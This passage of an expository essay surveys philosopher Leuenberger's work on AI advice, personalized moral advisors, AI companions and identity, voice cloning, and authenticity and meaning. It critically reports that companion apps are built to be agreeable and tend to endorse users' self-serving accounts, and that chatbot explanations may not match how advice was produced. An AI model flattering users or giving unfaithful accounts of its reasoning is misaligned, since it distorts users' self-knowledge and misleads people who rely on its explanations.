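The philosopher Richard Heersmink goes further and treats some digital records as literally part of the self. Leuenberger disagrees because, on the narrative view, the self is a perspective on a life, and a photo archive has no perspective. The practical difference is small, because Leuenberger still wants special protection for records that people depend on, such as the wearable-camera images that have helped some patients with memory disorders recall their past.

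The two 2024 articles are not fully consistent about how other people shape the self. In *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity*, which the journal accepted in February 2023, other people influence the self only indirectly, by affecting how a person sees their own life. In *Track Thyself?* they also define it directly, by opening and closing opportunities. Suppose an algorithm rejects someone's job applications for years and they never find out. On the later view, the algorithm has helped determine who they are, a conclusion that is hard to support on the earlier view.

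### Letting AI choose

Information about ourselves easily turns into advice. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has suggested that it will become rational to let AI pick our friends, jobs and political parties. Leuenberger gives two reasons to resist this in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*. Live Science published the piece as an edited excerpt from Leuenberger's chapter in the collection *AI Morality* (2024).

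The first reason is trust. If a friend says you should go on a date with his cousin Alex, you can consider whether he is sober, how well he knows you both and whether he just wants to get rid of a boring cousin. You can also ask him why he thinks you would get on. Leuenberger says people usually can't ask an AI system for its reasons, and companies keep their algorithms secret.

This objection fits some technologies better than others, and part of it is now dated. It applies to a recommender system that shows a film or a profile without explanation. Chatbots, however, will explain their advice at length if asked, although the explanation may not match how the advice was produced. Being able to ask for an explanation may not make people more careful, either. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites research in which people considered AI-based systems more trustworthy than human advisors,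 and other research in which such systems subtly influenced people's moral judgments.

Leuenberger's second reason would apply even to an AI that was always right about its user. People partly create who they are through their choices, but an AI that tells them who they are presents identity as something to look up. Leuenberger draws on Jean-Paul Sartre, for whom people have no fixed essence and must take responsibility for what they become, and she calls blindly following AI "a moral failure". An AI can list facts about someone, but that person must decide what the facts mean to them.

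Relying on AI also has practical drawbacks. Someone who always lets an AI choose their music, career or candidate may forget how to choose. Their identity may also "calcify", because a system that only suggests what suits them removes accidents such as moving to a city they dislike and taking up a new hobby as a result. The system's predictions can also come true because people consume what it recommends. Leuenberger accepts that designers could build systems that broaden people's tastes, so calcification results from how companies make money, not from recommendation itself.

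"Moral failure" is a harsh judgment from Leuenberger, whose account of authenticity leaves so much room for self-discovery. A system that helped the shy man of the earlier work accept his shyness would benefit him. Sartre also thought that people who ask for advice have already made a choice by choosing whom to ask. If so, a person who obeys an AI is still responsible for their life and has only forgotten it. The criticism therefore depends largely on the word "blindly", and few people would defend blind obedience to a human advisor either.

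### Should a moral advisor know its user?

Leuenberger's commentary on moral advice responds to Matthieu Queloz, her fellow doctoral student at Basel, who worked on the origins of concepts. Queloz's *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that all true things are connected in a web. If they are, a language model could use the truths it has to work out those it lacks. For example, it could infer that San Francisco is west of New York from the fact that New York is east of San Francisco.

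Queloz doubts that values are connected in this way. Honesty and kindness can conflict, and there may be no further truth that reconciles them. If so, a model can't fill the gaps in its moral knowledge by inference, and people have to decide more for themselves.

In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, Leuenberger (2025) argues that general-purpose advisors are preferable to personalized ones because practical deliberation is personal. An AI that knows its user's values could resolve the conflict as that user would, but the chapter on self-creation suggests a problem with relying on it. Its prediction is based on what the user has valued so far, and the user may mistake that prediction for a decision. A general advisor can set out the considerations while still leaving the user to weigh them.

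In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) extends this line of thought to general advisors. If values do not form a system, an advisor without personal data also lacks something, and turning off personalization will not supply it.

Others think personalization could help people know themselves. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose moral advisors trained on a person's own writing and other data. These would draw on past and present data, because people's moral views change. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, wants the user and the advisor to reason together, with the advisor pointing out where the user's behavior departs from the values they profess or aspire to. Such an advisor would do more than repeat a person's past back to them, so it would avoid much of what Leuenberger fears.

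In a reply to Lang, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz warns that personalized advice can turn an injustice into something the user must fix through self-improvement. Leuenberger has a similar worry about a shy man who changes himself to suit employers. An advisor that knew its user better would not solve either problem, and the question of who controls the advisor would remain.

### Correcting self-deception

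The best argument against Leuenberger is that people are often wrong about themselves and already depend on others to correct them. Leuenberger's own account of authenticity requires a self-narrative to fit the facts, so if people could learn the truth about themselves from their messages and calendar, authenticity would be a reason to look.

Leuenberger accepts much of this. In *Track Thyself?*, Leuenberger says we should compare technology with people's other flawed sources, not with an ideal. An imperfect algorithm may still be more accurate than a biased doctor. The blog version describes a man who rereads his old messages, realizes that he comes across as aloof, and can now try to get closer to the people he cares about. But Leuenberger expects an honest talk with a friend to be more useful than consumer neurotechnology or profiling.

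That ranking is probably right for headsets but less certain for profiling. As Leuenberger reports in the other 2024 article, a 2015 study by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found that computers judged personality from people's digital footprints more accurately than their friends and family did. The study mainly measured accuracy by agreement with people's own answers to a questionnaire, which is a poor way to find out whether they are deceiving themselves. Still, the computer's judgments predicted some life outcomes better than those answers did. Leuenberger's point that profiles mostly contain what the user already knows is true of a list of hobbies, but language models have since weakened it. A model that can read years of someone's messages could find a pattern they had never noticed and show them the evidence.

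It then matters how people take the correction. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, consider the risk that moral advice from machines will erode people's skills, and argue that it can improve their motivation by inspiring them. Something similar holds for self-knowledge. Suppose two men read in a model's output that they are less generous than they believe. One goes through the examples, finds them fair and resolves to change. The other agrees because the model is usually right. Leuenberger's objection to outsourcing one's identity applies only to the second man, though he too now has a truer picture of himself.

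## How do AI companions and cloned voices affect identity and meaning?

Trackers and profiles give people information about themselves, whereas an AI companion responds to what they say. In *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*, July 2026), Leuenberger argues that these responses can change a person's self-conception, the picture they have of who they are. The argument starts from relational identity, the idea that relationships and other people's reactions shape who someone is. For example, a woman whose friends laugh at her jokes comes to think of herself as funny.

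A chatbot could have the same effect, and many people now talk to one. Leuenberger notes in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, a summary of the article for the blog Justice Everywhere, that Replika, one of the most popular companion apps, passed 40 million users in 2025. Companies design these apps to be agreeable, nonjudgmental and adapted to each user's taste, and users can switch them off at any time. Leuenberger attributes both benefits and risks to these features.

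### What users may gain

Conversations with an AI companion are almost entirely about the user, since the AI has no life of its own to discuss. Leuenberger compares this to keeping a diary. For example, a woman can tell the app about the same quarrel with her sister for the fifth time, which would tire a friend, and she may notice that she always describes herself as blameless. People can also talk about things that embarrass them or would shock a human listener.

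Unlike a diary, a chatbot also offers interpretations. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) gives the example of someone who tells Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about an uncomfortable conversation at work. If Claude praises the user's courage, the user may see the episode in a way they would not have considered. The paper treats the chatbot here as a stand-in for another person who helps shape the story. Leuenberger thinks such affirmation can give people a more confident and positive view of themselves.

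Companions also let people explore their identity safely. A user can try out an idealized self, a different persona or a side they hide from everyone they know, or act out something immoral without hurting anyone. Leuenberger thinks this can lead to self-discovery and let people express parts of themselves they would otherwise suppress.

### How a self-conception can go wrong

The most obvious risk is bad feedback. A friend who was at the party knows how you behaved there and can ask others what they thought. An AI companion has only your account, and its agreeableness makes it likely to endorse that account. Leuenberger concludes that companions are poorly suited to correcting self-deception, which seems to conflict with the claim that they can help people uncover it. Both can be true only if the user does the uncovering, as the woman with the sister does, so the benefit will go mostly to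 people already willing to find fault with themselves.

AI companions can also fail to give users the feedback a person would. Suppose a man comes home angry most evenings and takes it out on his companion, calling it stupid, mocking its replies and threatening to delete it. Each time, it responds with an apology and a question about his day. A human partner would have shouted back, cried or left, and he would have learned something about how he treats people. After a year, he thinks of himself as blunt but easy to live with. When one of his remarks hurts a new girlfriend, he decides she is oversensitive because nobody has minded before.

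The app need not have told this man anything false about himself, because he drew a natural conclusion from a year without objections. He differs from a user who plays a villain for an evening and knows it is a game, though both might type the same words.

Another risk the article describes is that users' beliefs can conflict with their experience. Someone may be sure that a chatbot feels nothing and still feel loved by it. They then have trouble saying whether they are in a relationship or alone with an app, because either answer ignores something they know or something they feel.

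AI companions also spare people the difficult parts of a relationship. According to Leuenberger, commitment, vulnerability and getting through bad times give value both to relationships and to the identities they partly define. A husband who nurses his wife through an illness becomes someone who stays in hard times, but a user can't become that through an app that never needs anything. Users who stop practicing empathy may also find it harder to form human relationships, which could do more for their sense of self.

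The last two risks come from other people. A company can change or shut down a companion at any time, and weak privacy protection exposes users to surveillance. Friends and strangers may also look down on users, who then have to hide or defend part of their identity. Better software would do little to reduce this stigma, though it could reduce the other risks.

The article ends with design recommendations, and in the blog post Leuenberger gives the example of adjustable agreeableness. On a less agreeable setting, the angry man's companion might tell him to stop, or might end the conversation. But he likes the companion as it is and has no reason to change the setting. An adjustable companion would help people who already want honesty from it. To help him, the company would have to choose a less agreeable default or set a limit he could not remove, and either would restrict some of the freedom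 that makes exploration worthwhile.

### What studies of users have found

Many studies of AI companions measure loneliness or wellbeing, which differ from self-conception. The angry man might be less lonely than he was a year ago. A user could come to know herself better and feel worse as a result.

The best direct evidence on self-conception comes from a randomized experiment by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*. Participants talked online with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about either personal or impersonal topics. The researchers measured how participants saw their own personalities before and after the conversation, and gave the model a personality questionnaire. After personal conversations, participants' views of themselves had moved towards the model's traits. Longer conversations were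 associated with larger shifts, and participants' views of themselves became more similar across the group.

These results support Leuenberger's premise that an AI can take the place of the "other" who shapes a self-conception. But the mechanism is different, because participants came to see themselves as more like the chatbot, whatever it told them about themselves. If the angry man's companion seems gentle and patient, he may start to think that he is too. Users may also be slow to object to this influence, since participants whose self-conceptions shifted more tended to enjoy the conversation more.

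Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Welker and others in which two people's self-concepts converged after a single conversation, so the effect is not unique to machines. But millions of people can talk to the same model, whereas their friends differ. GPT-4o is also a general chatbot rather than a dedicated companion, and one conversation cannot show whether the shift lasts or how years with a companion would affect a person's self-concept.

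Chatbots and companions are also less distinct than their marketing suggests. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) combines a survey of 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT with 30 interviews. Users of both products moved between companionship and practical help, so Leuenberger's concerns probably apply to many people who have never installed a companion app.

Evidence for the benefits comes mainly from users' own reports. Kouros and Papa interviewed Replika users and observed them online, and found that the app gave them a safe space for self-expression and identity exploration. They compare it to the "backstage" described by the sociologist Erving Goffman, where people can drop the role they play in public. Some users surveyed for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) likewise described building confidence and practicing social skills. Such reports are good evidence that people feel free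 to explore but weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a user whom a chatbot had flattered into a false view of himself could give the same answer. Recruitment also introduces bias. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) drew its participants from Reddit communities about AI companionship and acknowledges that they are likely to be more invested in it than casual users.

The findings on loneliness are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, mostly because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer worked better than texting with a companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. The paper also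 cites a finding that 3% of Replika users credited the app with helping to prevent their suicide.

In a longitudinal experiment described in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), people who used a chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Lonely people may also turn to chatbots more, so this association does not prove that the chatbot made them lonely. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with people, which is close to Leuenberger's worry about missed human relationships. Leuenberger expects effects to vary from person to person, and the research reviewed in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) supports this, showing differences by age, attachment style and pattern of use.

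Most of the risks Leuenberger describes develop slowly, and a loss of empathy or a distorted self-image could take years to appear. Yet most research on companions looks at users at a single point in time, according to RC Trust's *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (2026). *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that researchers also have little access to data from the popular apps. The claim that a companion's lack of resistance makes cruel users misjudge themselves is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare how they describe themselves with how people who know them describe them.

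### Norms for relationships with AI

Leuenberger also contributed to *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, a much larger project on what people should expect from AI in a social role. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) observe that the same behavior can be right in one relationship and wrong in another. A financial advice chatbot can reasonably decline to discuss personal matters when a lonely user asks for comfort, but the same response from a mental health app would be alarming. Brian Earp and Sebastian Porsdam Mann led the paper, which has 62 authors from philosophy, psychology, law and other fields, so its individual claims can't be assumed to be Leuenberger's own.

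The paper adapts a model of human relationships in which each type calls for some of four cooperative functions and rules out others.

| Function | What it does between people | Typical relationship | What changes with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Meets needs without expecting repayment | Close friends; parent and child | The AI does not tire, but it has no concern for the user and no welfare for the user to protect |
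| Transaction | Keeps exchanges fair and mutually useful | Customer and seller | The real exchange is between the user and the provider |
| Hierarchy | Coordinates people with unequal authority | Boss and employee | The AI may lack legitimate authority because it cannot take moral responsibility |
| Mating | Helps people find and keep sexual partners, potentially to raise children | Romantic partners | The AI can simulate desire, and its constant compliance may raise expectations of human partners |

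A parent who refuses to feed a hungry child fails at care, while a restaurant owner who refuses to feed a customer who won't pay is usually just keeping to the terms of a transaction. In a US sample, ratings of these relationship norms predicted people's moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. Because the model describes people's expectations without showing that they are right, the paper's ethical recommendations need further premises.

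Most relationships with an AI also involve a third party, the provider. Earp and colleagues compare the provider with parents who hire a nanny. If they have to let the nanny go, good parents will help the child through the change. A company has no comparable concern for a user who has grown attached to a chatbot, and it may profit from strengthening the attachment.

Replika's users found this out when an update stopped the app from responding to sexual advances. In the paper's terms, the companion's role changed overnight from care and mating to care alone. The change was likely to hurt users because they felt so close to their companions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology.

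The third party also makes the conflict between belief and experience harder to resolve through design. If an app often reminds users that it is a commercial product, they may feel disappointed that their friend does not care about them. With fewer reminders, they may trust it too much and disclose more than they should. Adjustable agreeableness would not help with this.

Benjamin Lange (2026), one of the 62 authors, has since argued that the central problem is who holds power over the interaction. When a company changes a companion in a way that hurts the user, the user cannot make up with the company that made the decision, because they talk only to the chatbot. Lange's proposals include some assurance of continuity. Some users could avoid much of the problem by running an open model on their own computer, where no provider can alter it remotely. Leuenberger's point about dependence is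 therefore strongest for commercial apps, while the points about agreeableness and empathy would also apply to a private model.

### Cloned voices

A voice clone copies part of a person's identity. Berkowitz and Sweeney argued that the voice's connection to identity creates a risk beyond the usual worries about cloning, which are fraud, blackmail and lost income. In *The Role of the Voice for Identity and Implications for Voice Cloning*, Leuenberger (2025) takes up their argument, examines how the voice is connected with different dimensions of identity, and concludes that lawmakers should take these connections into account.

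The dimensions should be separated because a clone can affect one and not another. A criminal who phones a mother in her son's voice exploits the way she recognizes him, but may not harm his sense of who he is. An actor who hears his clone advertise a product he despises may feel that someone has made him say it, even if every listener knows from a label that the voice is artificial. A woman who has lost her speech to illness may want a clone of her old voice so that she can sound like herself again, and a law that treated all cloning as a threat to identity would not serve her interests.

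Research supports parts of this account. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* concludes that clones are highly convincing, though not always. Participants heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When a real clip was paired with a clone of the same speaker, the median participant said yes 83.3% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1% for clips of two similar-sounding people.

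The effect on a person's own sense of identity is less certain. *When voices can be cloned* reviews studies showing that people's brains process their own voice differently from other voices, but cautions that this does not show that cloning threatens identity. It also describes research in which people who rely on devices to speak judged AI-generated voices partly by whether they recognized themselves in them, so an artificial voice can also become part of someone's identity.

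### Authenticity and meaning in life

In her current project, Leuenberger moves from identity to meaning in life. According to the project description at the University of Zurich, she examines whether people can have a meaningful relationship with an AI companion, or with someone they have met only in virtual reality. She also examines whether writing a poem with ChatGPT is meaningful, and whether virtual-reality games can add meaning by allowing new ways of acting.

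All of Leuenberger's published views on AI concern users' identity, their relationships and what makes their lives meaningful. No title on the Zurich publication list in late November 2026 was about human extinction or loss of control over AI, and the work on companions doesn't indicate Leuenberger's opinion on either.

The project's main theoretical result so far is *The Value of Authenticity for Meaning in Life* (2026). Leuenberger assumes that people's lives gain meaning when they contribute to something valuable outside themselves, such as knowledge, beauty or the good of others. This standard is objective, unlike the personal meaning in the work on brain treatments. By this standard, someone could feel that a life spent collecting bottle caps was deeply meaningful and be mistaken.

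The argument starts from crises of meaning, in which people worry that things like art and science are missing from their own lives, not that the world has too little of them. A valuable action therefore makes a person's life more meaningful only if it is their own, and Leuenberger thinks this is a matter of degree. If you help a stranger because your friends pressure you, the help is less your own than if they convince you that it is right. Leuenberger calls making an action one's own "appropriation" and, following the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, understands authenticity this way. Authentic people are present in what they do, choose it, identify with it and express themselves through it. Their authentic actions add more meaning to their lives because those actions are more fully their own.

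The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that people make values their own through attachment. Leuenberger replies with the case of a man who finds art tedious but pretends to love it to win a woman's heart. He is attached to the relationship that follows, but she loves and trusts someone he invented. Under Leuenberger's earlier account of authenticity, a liar could be authentic as long as he knew he was lying. The new account is stricter and fits better with the ordinary idea of being genuine.

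The opposite case is less convincing. Leuenberger describes a scientist who makes great discoveries authentically but sees the work only as a way to earn a living and would stop if she could afford to. One could reply that she has not made the discoveries fully her own, because she cares only about the salary. Leuenberger also claims that people who act authentically are more fully the cause of what they do. This is hard to see in the example of helping a stranger, who gets the same help from the same person either way. The argument can do without this claim, because ownership alone may explain why the two acts matter differently to the helper's life.

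Critics of authenticity often ask why it would be good for a sadist to be true to himself. Leuenberger answers that authenticity only strengthens the effect, good or bad, that an action already has on the meaning of a person's life. On this view, someone who blows up the Sphinx out of conviction makes their life less meaningful than someone who does it under pressure. Awkwardly, a cruel person also seems to gain less meaning from a kind act, because it is out of character. She replies that people can change, that even an inauthentic good deed adds some meaning, and that a cruel person has further reason to become sincerely kind.

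The article is not about AI, although the title of Leuenberger's talk for PhilTechTalks included "implications for emerging technologies". Still, its account suggests an answer about the poem. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a birthday poem and sends the first result has put little of themselves into it, while someone who rejects ten drafts, keeps two lines and writes the rest around a shared memory has made it much more their own. A rule based only on whether people used AI would get some cases wrong, because the answer depends on how they took part.

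AI companions are a harder case because a shy user may be more honest with Replika than with anyone else, and in that sense more authentic. But if authenticity only strengthens meaning that is already there, honesty alone cannot make the relationship meaningful. The user would also have to contribute to something of value beyond themselves, and they cannot benefit a companion that has no welfare. The conversations might still help indirectly if the user later found the courage to be as honest with a friend.
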